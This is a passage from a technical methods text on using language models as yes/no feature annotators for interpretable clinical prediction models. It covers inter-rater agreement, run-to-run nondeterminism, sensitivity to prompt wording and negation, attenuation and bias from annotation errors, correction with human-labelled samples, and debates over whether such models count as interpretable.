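The analyst should report these figures separately for each question, because an average can hide a useless one. If nineteen questions are answered with 95% accuracy and one with 50%, the average is almost 93%.

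### Agreement beyond chance

If two people often disagree about a question, their reference answers can't show whether the model is right. The simplest measure is the share of texts on which they agree, but, as with the distilled answerers, it can be high just because nearly every answer is "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

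Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each gave the same number of "yes" answers as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two nurses answer three questions about the same 100 notes and agree on 90 of them each time:

| Question | Both "yes" | One "yes", one "no" | Both "no" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
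|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient smoke? | 45 | 10 | 45 | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| Does the patient live alone? | 10 | 10 | 80 | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Has the patient missed medication? | 1 | 10 | 89 | 88.7% | 0.11 |

For the second question, each nurse says "yes" for 15 notes. By chance they would both say "yes" 0.15² = 2.25% of the time and both say "no" 0.85² = 72.25% of the time, for a total of 74.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.61. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many textbooks set it at 0.80.

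Kappa can be low even when people answer carefully. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts labelled steps in the work of AI agents and agreed on 92.6% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". A version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% gave 0.853. The sample contained too few of the other labels to show whether the experts could recognise them reliably. Adding more texts that are likely to get the rarer answers helps more than choosing a formula that gives a higher score.

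### How accurate the answers are

In a 2024 paper, Benara and colleagues tested language models' yes/no answers on 54 datasets, each with one question and known answers. The models did fairly well on average, but on "Is the input about math research?" they were right only about half the time. The texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation, so the models answered "yes" to most of them. Sensitivity was high and specificity very low. Benara and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of the task and the lack of prompts written for it.

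Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran a closely similar study with current models, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes/no question from each of 14 political science articles and 100 texts per question. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the three authors, who are doctoral students, answered the questions. The study reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters.

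Agreement among the students varied widely by question. Their alpha was 0.87 for whether a text contained negative campaigning and −0.02 for whether it used emotive rhetoric, where pairs of students agreed on only 53% of texts. On the seven questions the students answered most consistently, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

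Recent models therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This standard is fairly low, because the students had no training in the task and worked from rules reconstructed from the published articles. But a study with a single human reader, like the radiologist who checked CHiLL's answers, would not have shown how unclear some questions were.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven clearer questions, the models agreed with one student 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when those two differed. Researchers can therefore find difficult texts without having people read every text, by running several models and giving people the texts on which the models disagree.

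Accuracy also depends on what a question asks. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten yes/no features on 500 tweets and 500 posts from ChangeMyView. Some features were surface cues, such as exclamation marks, and others needed interpretation, such as sentiment or metaphor. Three experts answered for every text, agreeing with a kappa of 0.69, and their majority answer was the reference. The average F1 was 0.80 for GPT-5-chat, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Letting a model reason at length before answering lowered the score by two to four points.

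A method that used text embeddings instead of asking a language model scored only 0.56. It matched the language models on exclamation marks and topics, but did much worse on sentiment, political charge and metaphor. Distilled answerers that predict answers from an embedding may have the same weakness, so tests of them should use the largest samples for questions that need interpretation. The language models could also do badly on a single feature without it being obvious, because their scores are averages over ten features.

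### Repeating the same prompt

After measuring how accurately the language model answers each question, the analyst can test consistency by changing one thing at a time. Repeating an identical prompt shows how much the answers vary from randomness in the language model alone.

Much of that randomness comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran five models five times on the same prompts. Agreement between the runs, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 with it at 0.7. Analysts should therefore extract features at temperature zero wherever the service allows it.

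Even then the answers can vary. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a service processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations, so an answer can depend on how busy the service is. The company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to this cause in September 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes its finding that ordinary processors have the same problem as graphics chips. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company's fix gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, but reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 61.5%.

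A tiny numerical difference can flip a one-word answer only if "yes" and "no" are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that longer outputs vary more because one changed token affects all the later ones, so a model that writes out its reasoning first is more likely to change its answer.

A model's soft answers (probabilities) can vary between runs even when its hard answers (the option it picks) stay the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The probability it gave the first one ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, always above 0.5, so a hard answer would have been the same every time. They report the same spread at temperature zero. Because they tested only one pair of texts,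 the result doesn't show how often such swings happen.

Consistency across repeated runs also needs a separate score for each question. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) did this for 11 habits of distorted thinking, with five runs per text. Agreement between runs was moderate to substantial, and GPT-4 was more consistent than the newer GPT-4o.

### Rewording the question

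If the answers agree when a question is repeated, the analyst can test whether they change when it is reworded. Subasic and colleagues gave each of the five models five wordings of the same task. The average kappa across wordings was far below the 0.89 for repeats, although the paper reports it as 0.24 in the text and 0.40 in the table of results. Kappa was between 0.26 and 0.39 for four yes/no questions about the quality of a conversation, and 0.69 for checking whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence.

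Part of the drop may come from real differences in meaning. One wording asks whether a reply is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. Annotators who rated whether pairs of wordings required the same task gave an average of only 76 out of 100. But ten people who scored texts with the same varied instructions reached a kappa of 0.80, so the wordings affected the models more than they affected people.

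For yes/no tasks, Subasic and colleagues also found that the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. This is less alarming than the low kappas, which may be partly due to one of the answers being rare. An analyst who rewords a question should therefore check both kappa and the share of answers that change.

If the answers change a lot when a question is reworded, averaging over several wordings can help. On three datasets with human ratings, averaging over five wordings instead of using only the original raised the correlation between the models' scores and the human scores from 0.42 to 0.54, from 0.47 to 0.55 and from 0.49 to 0.54. Scoring each text then takes five times as much computation.

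### Opposite questions and a bias towards "yes"

Asking the opposite question shows whether a model favours one answer regardless of the text. "Does this patient live alone?" and "Does this patient live with someone?" should get one "yes" and one "no" if the note contains the answer. Questions worded "Does the note mention...?" are an exception, because both should get a "no" if the note doesn't discuss the subject.

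Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether they disagreed with it. The English part covers 3,394 questions about legal texts. These percentages come from the paper's counts:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
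| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

A model that never contradicted itself would have a sum of 100%. The first four models must have answered "yes" to both questions in at least 20% to 30% of cases. GPT-4o's sum is close to 100%, but it may still have contradicted itself, answering "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both. Braun used a temperature of 1, so random variation explains some of the contradictions, but it doesn't explain why the first four models all answered "yes" to both more often than "no" to both.

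Braun reaches the opposite conclusion, that models are biased towards "no" in English. The evidence is a comparison with a neutral prompt that offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". The models did reject the first option more often when asked "Do you agree?" But answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the first option, and Braun compares those answers with how often the models had chosen the second. All five models answered "no" to this question less often than they had chosen the first option. The neutral prompt also always listed the same option first, which may have made the models choose it too often.

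The direction of the bias probably depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Some models were strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". The paper measures each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no", and uses the lower of the two as the model's score. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 0, even if "yes" is usually right. Only 9 of the 29 models beat random guessing. The equivalent score for a feature question is the lower of its sensitivity and specificity, which is a good single number for ranking questions.

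Negation can introduce errors. Hasan and colleagues found gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that had the same meaning but expressed the negation differently. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models often repeat their original answer when "not" is added to a question. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), three of seven small open models got more than 85% right on all three tests of negation, while the other four scored below 60% on one of them. These tests use short, artificial sentences, so the error rates won't carry over to clinical notes. The results are still a good reason to write "Does this patient live with another adult?" rather than "Does this patient not live alone?"

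### Changing the order and the answering model

The analyst can test whether questions in the same prompt influence each other by reversing their order and by asking each question separately. Camuffo and colleagues recommend both checks whenever a prompt covers several criteria.

Having a different language model answer the same questions shows how much the answers depend on the model. Two models with similar test scores can still answer many questions differently. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models that each got more than 60% correct gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Disagreement should usually be lower on yes/no questions, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

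Disagreement between two models on a yes/no question also sets a minimum error rate, without anyone reading the texts. If the question has a definite answer, exactly one model is wrong each time they disagree, so two models that disagree on 18% of texts have an average error rate of at least 9%. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, because both models may be wrong.

Models agree with each other most when the categories have clear definitions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests by type, and every pair had a kappa above 0.9. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged how an argument would change a person's belief, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. These eight models still agreed more with each other than with people.

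### When consistent answers are wrong

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger study. Sixteen models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rated seven aspects of the teaching. Their ratings matched each other much better than they matched those of trained experts. The models' ratings of different aspects were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were, as if the models were rating the lesson's overall quality.

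The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts had watched videos of the lessons and the models had only transcripts. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned, and many of the models' ratings were negatively related to learning. Combining the models' ratings made this worse, even when only unanimous votes counted. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the error, so most of it was common to all of them. The models were rating a difficult concept on a scale, and they should answer a question about smoking far more accurately. But models can share the same errors, so a majority vote among them can't replace reference answers.

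### Revising questions and retesting after updates

The statistician Bin Yu argues that a conclusion from data should survive reasonable changes in how people collect and analyse it, a principle Yu calls stability. In a question-based model, the choices that could change include the wording of the questions and the language model that answers them. Yang and Wang likewise treat the language model as part of an analysis's specification, alongside choices such as which variables to include.

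To apply the principle, an analyst can combine three wordings of the questions with two answering models, then fit the final model to each of the six resulting tables of answers. If living alone raises the predicted risk in all six, the finding doesn't depend on those choices. If it does so in only three, the analyst shouldn't present it as a finding about patients. The changes must be reasonable, though, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its answers reflect the model more than the question.

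The tests also suggest how to repair a question:

- If people disagree with each other, the question needs a definition, examples and a rule for borderline cases. For a question about whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 this way. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small older ones got worse with the longer instructions.
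- If people agree but the model has low specificity, the question should name the cases it wrongly includes. "Is this about mathematics itself, rather than a field that uses mathematics?" might separate the chemistry papers that misled the models in 2024.
- If a question combines several facts, it should be split. "Does the patient have a complex medical history?" could become one question about the number of chronic diseases and another about recent hospital stays.
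- If the answers still change with the wording or the model, the analyst should drop the question, or store an average over wordings when the text really is ambiguous.

A revised question needs to be tested on a new sample of texts, because wording that fixes the errors in one set may not work on others. The reliability filter for features that come from comparing texts also needs to be tested on a new sample. It removes scores that are mostly noise, but it can't detect a consistent error.

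Commercial services sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the analyst should request a dated version and record it with the exact prompt and settings. An open model on the hospital's own computers doesn't change until somebody replaces it. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and running the model on them before and after every version change. If the set has 200 texts per question, all with reference answers, the analyst can recalculate sensitivity and specificity without anyone having to read more texts.

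A newer language model may answer more accurately and still cause problems. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on identical prompts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for tasks with objective answers, 0.68 for judging conversations and only 0.25 for judging summaries. Suppose an update raises the sensitivity for "lives alone" from 64% to 90%. The final model's weights were fitted to the old answers, including their errors, so its predicted risks may be off even though more answers are right. Before switching, the hospital should rerun every question on the training notes with the new version and refit the weights.

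## What wrong answers do to the fitted model, and how to correct for them

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the final model is for. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) distinguishes prediction problems, where the aim is to forecast an outcome from a text, from estimation problems, where the aim is to learn how something described in the text relates to the outcome. A hospital that only wants to rank patients by risk has a prediction problem, while a doctor who reads the weight on "lives alone" as a fact about patients has an estimation problem.

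Prediction doesn't require correct answers. The fitting routine estimates how often patients with a "yes" return to hospital, whatever that "yes" means, so an answering model that makes the same mistakes in training and in use may do little harm. When the goal is to estimate the weights themselves, the same mistakes distort them, and collecting more texts doesn't remove the distortion.

### How unrelated errors shrink a difference

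The simplest errors have nothing to do with the outcome. Among patients who live alone, for example, those the answering model misses return to hospital as often as those it finds. Let r1 be the return rate of patients who live alone and r0 the rate of everyone else. Each group of answers is a mixture of the two kinds of patient, so define

A = P(true yes | answered yes)

B = P(true yes | answered no)

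The return rate is A·r1 + (1 − A)·r0 among patients with a "yes" and B·r1 + (1 − B)·r0 among those with a "no". Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed difference = (A − B) × (r1 − r0)

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Suppose that 30% of patients who live alone return and 10% of the others do. The true difference is 20 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of 1.35 in a logistic regression with this one question. Suppose also that the answering model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that 200 of 1,000 patients live alone. The model answers "yes" for 180 of those 200 and for 80 of the other 800, so A is 180/260, or 0.69. Of its 740 "no" answers, 20 are wrong, so B is 20/740, or 0.03. The table also shows the result when living alone is more or less common.

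| Share who live alone | A | B | Observed difference | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 16 points | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 13 points | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.002 | 3 points | 0.30 |

In every row, 90% of the answers are right. The last row is much worse because the 18 correct "yes" answers are mixed with 98 wrong ones. For a rare feature like this, raising the specificity to 99% would bring the observed difference up to 13 points, while raising the sensitivity to 99% would leave it at about 3.

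The shrunken weight is the right one for prediction. In the second row, the model correctly predicts that 24% of patients with a "yes" return. But if a nurse confirms that a patient lives alone, the risk is 30%, and the model still predicts 24%. The prediction can also be wrong at a new hospital, even if the answering model is just as accurate there. If only 2% of patients there live alone, the risk after a "yes" is 13%. For the predictions to stay accurate, the answering model's error rates and the share of patients with the feature both have to stay the same after deployment.

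### Errors related to the outcome

Errors that depend on the outcome can reverse a difference as well as shrink it. Suppose that, in the example with 200 patients living alone, sicker patients have longer notes, and the answering model often overlooks a single sentence about the home in a long note. It correctly answers "yes" for 126 of the 140 who won't return, but for only 12 of the 60 who will. It never gives a wrong "yes". The return rate is then 12/138, or 9%, among patients with a "yes", and 128/862, or 15%, among those with a "no". Living alone now seems to protect patients, even though 93.8% of the answers are correct.

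Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an exact formula for such cases:

observed difference = (A − B) × true difference + k1·D1 + k0·D0

D1 is the average outcome of the true cases that the model finds minus the average outcome of those it misses. D0 is the average outcome of the false "yes" cases minus that of the correct "no" cases. The factor k1 is A·m + B·(1 − m), where m is the share of true cases that the model misses, and k0 is the corresponding factor for false "yes" answers. In the example, the first term is 18.6 points. The second is −24.7 points, because the patients the model finds return far less often than those it misses. The third is zero, so the sum is about −6 points.

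Farahat found errors like these when a language model marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements were for remote jobs. A regression on the model's answers estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more than comparable jobs, while the corrected estimate was about 15%. Almost all of the model's "yes" answers were right, so an analyst who checked only those would have approved it. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than the ones it found. It tended to catch the word "remote" near the top of a short advertisement and miss a single mention in a long one, and the longer advertisements were for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many it missed.

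In the tenth of the advertisements where remote work was most common, remote jobs paid about 5% more according to the employers' own labels but about 4% less according to the language model's. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, the 95% interval from the uncorrected regression never contained the corrected value.

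### How one question takes another's weight

Ludwig and colleagues give general formulas for the bias in linear regression. If the language model measures the outcome, then

fitted weights = true weights + weights from regressing the errors on the features

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a language model scores one group half a point too high and another group of equal size half a point too low. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by a full point.

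In Yang and Wang's simulation of a drug trial, a language model reads patients' notes to decide who had a bad reaction, and the drug's true weight is 1.0. Random errors in 15% of the answers reduce the estimate to 0.62. Two other answering models are right about 94% of the time, but one misses reactions mostly among treated patients, which lowers the estimate to 0.37, and the other mostly among untreated patients, which raises it to 1.43. High average accuracy limits the number of errors, but the bias depends on which texts they occur in.

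In a question-based model, the language model measures the features, and the formula is longer. For question j it is

fitted weight j = Lj1 × (true weight 1) + … + Ljd × (true weight d) + ej

To find Ljk, an analyst would regress the true answers to question k on all the machine answers and take the weight on machine answer j. The true answers leave part of the outcome unexplained, and the last term, ej, comes from regressing that part on the machine answers. This term is zero when the machine's errors are unrelated to the unexplained part. With a single yes/no question, L is A − B. Logistic regression behaves similarly but doesn't follow this formula exactly.

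The formula shows how a badly measured feature passes some of its weight to a related one. Suppose that 20% of patients live alone, 20% are widowed and 12% are both. Living alone raises the risk of readmission by 20 points, and being widowed adds nothing. The language model always answers the question about widowhood correctly, but answers the one about living alone with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. In a linear regression on both answers, living alone gets a weight of 11.5 points and being widowed gets 5.4. Some of the patients with a wrong "no" for living alone are widowed, so the answer about widowhood helps to identify them. A reader would wrongly conclude that widowhood itself raises the risk.

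A badly answered question can also gain weight if the language model wrongly answers "yes" mostly for patients with some other serious condition. This may be why CHiLL gave narrowed heart arteries an implausibly large weight.

### When another model or prompt changes the conclusion

Language models make different mistakes, so replacing one with another can change a study's result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The paper defines "LLM hacking" as any false conclusion that results from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberate or accidental. The researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 tasks from published social science, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis,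 they fitted one logistic regression to human labels and another to a language model's labels.

GPT-4o's labels produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of case, the error rate was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. On one task, a model's labels had an F1 of 93%, yet half the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

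Some of these disagreements are less serious than they sound, because a result close to the significance threshold can cross it after a few labels change, even if the estimated difference hardly moves. But even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by an average of 41%.

A researcher could easily manipulate the findings by choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results. This could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had no true difference, and reverse 68% of the true differences. Such high figures are to be expected with at least 90 combinations of model and prompt for each hypothesis, so Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

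In those tests the language model labelled the outcome, but similar problems occur when it measures a feature. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts per model, and related the labels to later share prices. The size of the relationship and even its direction changed with the model and prompt.

In *LLM-Measure*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested whether hotel reviews that overload readers with information are rated less helpful, and found that the sign of the weight on information overload depended on how they measured it. On the same 10,000 reviews, the weight was −0.018 when an older method measured overload from the mix of topics, +0.024 when a language model scored each review in reply to a prompt, and −0.044 when they computed the score from the language model's internal numbers. All three were statistically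 significant. Yang and colleagues attribute the positive weight to measurement error in the prompted scores, because earlier research had found a negative relationship. That is plausible, but without human ratings of overload the comparison can't show which measure is right.

Published findings can change in the same way. Yang and Wang replaced the human graders in a trial of a school reading programme with eight language models. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 for the human grades. Researchers studying Russian television had originally found that news broadcasts linked officials more with good economic news than with bad, but two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

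### Correcting with a sample of human answers

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, dividing the observed difference by A − B gives the true difference. In the example with overlooked long notes, though, the division would change −6.2 points to −6.6, which is further from the true value of +20. A safer correction uses human answers for some of the texts and doesn't assume any pattern of errors.

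The earlier check of 2,000 notes provides a simple correction of this kind. The errors found in the notes that people read scale up to about 40 wrong answers among the 200 "yes" answers and 90 among the "no" answers. The corrected number of patients living alone is therefore 200 − 40 + 90 = 250.

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning extend this to regression weights. Logistic regression finds the weights for which certain sums over all the texts equal zero. Each text contributes

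m = answer × (outcome − predicted probability)

to the sum for each question. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the corrected contribution in this form:

m(machine) + (R/π) × [m(human) − m(machine)]

R is 1 if a person answered the questions about that text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the analyst selected the text for a person to read. The procedure is:

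1. The language model answers every question about every text.
2. The analyst draws a random sample of texts, recording each text's probability of selection, and people answer the same questions about the sample.
3. For each text in the sample, a program computes how much m changes when the human answers replace the machine answers, and divides the change by π.
4. The program adds these changes to the machine-based sums for all the texts and finds the weights that make the totals zero.

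R/π averages 1, so the machine terms cancel on average, leaving the human term. Before making this correction, design-based supervised learning trains a model on the sample to predict the human answer from the machine answers, the outcome and other known facts. It then uses that prediction in place of the machine answer. A better prediction makes the weights more precise, but a poor one doesn't bias them.

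Both methods assume that the human answers are correct, that the selection probabilities are known, and that every text had some chance of being selected. An analyst who checks only the "yes" answers, or whichever notes are easiest to read, violates the last two conditions.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the language model's probabilities, rather than only its preferred answer, can make the corrected estimates more precise. Leakage isn't a concern here, because the human answers determine what the weights mean. A question-based model needs software that corrects errors in its features. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists the R package pspa as correcting errors in both features and outcomes, and ipd as correcting errors only in outcomes.

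### How many human answers are enough

Ludwig and colleagues tested a simple form of the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. In each trial, they used 5,000 bills but only 250 of the human labels. The corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels. The corrected estimates were also always more precise on average than estimates based only on the human labels.

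Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic. They found that corrections, including design-based supervised learning, reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20%. One reason may be that many of their datasets were small. The human sample could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which left little for the machine labels to add. The two studies also measured different things, and an estimate can be closer to the truth on average but still fall short of statistical significance.

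A few hundred notes are therefore a reasonable start for a hospital with ten questions, since one reader can answer all ten about each note. Rare features need more, because a condition that affects 2% of patients appears in only about five notes in a simple random sample of 250. Farahat therefore samples separately within groups of similar texts and within the "yes" and "no" answers, and reads more of the "no" answers where missed cases are likely.

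The corrected weights are meant for true answers, so predictions get worse if the hospital uses them with machine answers. In the earlier example, a patient with a machine "yes" would get a predicted risk of 30% instead of 24%. A hospital that wants both good predictions and weights that describe patients should fit two versions of the model, an uncorrected one for calculating risks and a corrected one for interpretation.

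### Correcting without human answers

Latent-class models estimate error rates from several machine answers to the same question, treating the true answer as a hidden, or latent, class. In the simplest version, the true answer for each text is "yes" with probability θ. A language model answers "yes" with probability s when the true answer is "yes" and with probability f when it is "no". If each text gets ten independent answers, the number of "yes" answers should cluster around 10s for texts whose true answer is "yes" and around 10f for the rest. A program finds the values of θ, s and f that best fit the observed counts.

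The weak point is the word "independent". Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge whether solutions to reasoning problems were correct, ten times per solution. Repeats of the same question mostly got the same answer, right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two repeats, N repeats are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

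independent answers. With ρ = 0.8, ten repeats are worth 1.22, and even an unlimited number is worth only 1.25. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

The standard latent-class model assumes that the repeats are independent. Ten identical wrong answers would then be almost impossible, so this agreement leads to a low estimate of the error rate. Zhang and Martinez tested the method in 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, and it underestimated the total error rate in all of them. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrong "yes" answers never contained the true value.

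An improved version, a beta-binomial model, gives each text its own probability of getting a "yes" and also estimates ρ. It generally needs at least five repeats per text, and the answering model must answer "yes" more often for true cases than for false ones. On the balanced half of the benchmark, its interval for the rate of wrong "yes" answers contained the true value 90% of the time. But these intervals spanned about half of the range from 0 to 1 on average, so they were often uninformative. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25, ten repeats and ρ = 0.75, the estimate was still 0.10 too low.

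Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the answering model makes every time. If the model always interprets "manages by herself at home" as living alone, ten repeats will all return "yes" even if she lives with someone.

Different language models are more likely to make different mistakes. Egami and Shin use answers from at least three models or prompts and estimate a sensitivity s and a false "yes" rate f for each, allowing both to vary from text to text. A simplified form of their correction replaces each answer a, stored as 1 or 0, with

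(a − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a "yes" becomes 1.125 and a "no" becomes −0.125. True cases then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and false cases average 0, so the errors cancel in the regression. The full method combines answers from several models so that small mistakes in estimating s and f matter less.

This method needs no human answers, but it assumes that the models' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true answer, the outcome and measured properties of the text, such as its length or embedding. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold, because language models share much of their training data. Egami and Shin can test some consequences of the assumption when they have more than three sets of answers.

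A few human answers help here too. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct answers for 10% of the texts, the average error in the estimated share of true cases fell from 12 percentage points to 3, in the settings where the answering model was biased towards true cases. They chose texts with the same mix of true and false cases as the whole set, which a random sample would match only roughly. The human answers did not improve the classification of the remaining texts, so they would improve an estimate for a whole hospital but not the answer about an individual patient.

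## Judging whether the finished model is interpretable

A hospital may still not know whether to call its model interpretable after choosing the questions carefully, measuring the accuracy of the answers and correcting the weights. Researchers disagree, mostly because they judge different parts of the model. Some look at how the answers combine, some at how the language model reaches each answer, and some at how often the answers are right.

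### The case for yes

Grari and colleagues argue that their question trees are interpretable. They define interpretability as an explicit decision path of meaningful steps that people can inspect, understand and verify. They also want decisions to be contestable, meaning that a person can challenge the conditions a decision relies on. If the tree diagnoses tuberculosis because a patient is coughing up blood, she can point out that she isn't. With an ordinary neural network, she would have no such specific condition to challenge.

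The step from answers to prediction fully supports this view. Anyone who has the answers can follow the branches, or add up the weights, and get exactly the program's prediction. The questions are also short, averaging about 80 characters in the four-level trees for tuberculosis, where the average patient passed through three of them. Because the questions are worded plainly, the trees can be compared with medical sources such as the World Health Organization. Five symptoms, including fever and weight loss, appeared in both. The trees also used two symptoms that the sources didn't list, and left out four that the sources listed. A tree built on word counts is just as exact, but a rule like "nasal ≤ 0.238" is hard to compare with a medical textbook.

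Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can still give false or inconsistent answers, and that a right to contest a decision is useful only where an institution gives people a practical way to do so.

### The case for no

The opposing view is that most of the difficult work happens before the final model receives its inputs. Deciding from three pages of notes whether a patient lives alone is much harder than adding 1.2 to a score, and it is done by a network with billions of weights whose workings the analyst can't see. The analyst wrote the question, but nothing guarantees that the network responds to what the question describes. It might answer that a patient lives alone because the notes describe someone old and frail.

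Debole and colleagues found a large mismatch of this kind in images. They asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each of 39 features, such as glasses or a smile, was present in photographs of celebrities. A small network learned to imitate the answers, and a linear model used its output to predict each celebrity's recorded gender. The combined model predicted gender as well as one trained on people's labels for the features, with an F1 of 0.95 for both, so testing only the final predictions would not have revealed a difference. But its average AUROC for recognising the features was only 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the other model. Some scores in the same comparison are far below 0.5, which is strange for an AUROC, so the gap is more informative than the exact values.

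Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts altogether. They gave an image classifier random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as its concepts, and it still named more than 85% of the pictures in a standard dataset correctly. The explanation is simple algebra. Many such classifiers compute the concept scores c from an image embedding e with one table of weights, and the class scores s from c with another:

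c = W₁e and s = W₂c, so s = (W₂W₁)e

Multiplying the two tables gives a single table that maps the embedding to the classes. With enough concepts, the second table can undo the first, so the model can classify directly from the embedding. The reader sees a list of named concepts with weights, but the names have no effect on the result.

Hard answers from a language model largely prevent this failure. If an analyst asked whether each discharge note mentions "hboxpfschan", the language model would answer "no" every time, and a column of zeros can't predict anything. The objection is stronger for soft answers, because of leakage, and for distilled answerers that start from an opaque embedding.

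### The case for "it depends"

McInerney and colleagues write that a model's interpretability depends on how closely the language model's answers match what the experts meant by their questions. On this view, the language model is a measuring instrument. A doctor can use a potassium reading without knowing how the laboratory's analyser works, because the laboratory has tested it on samples with known concentrations.

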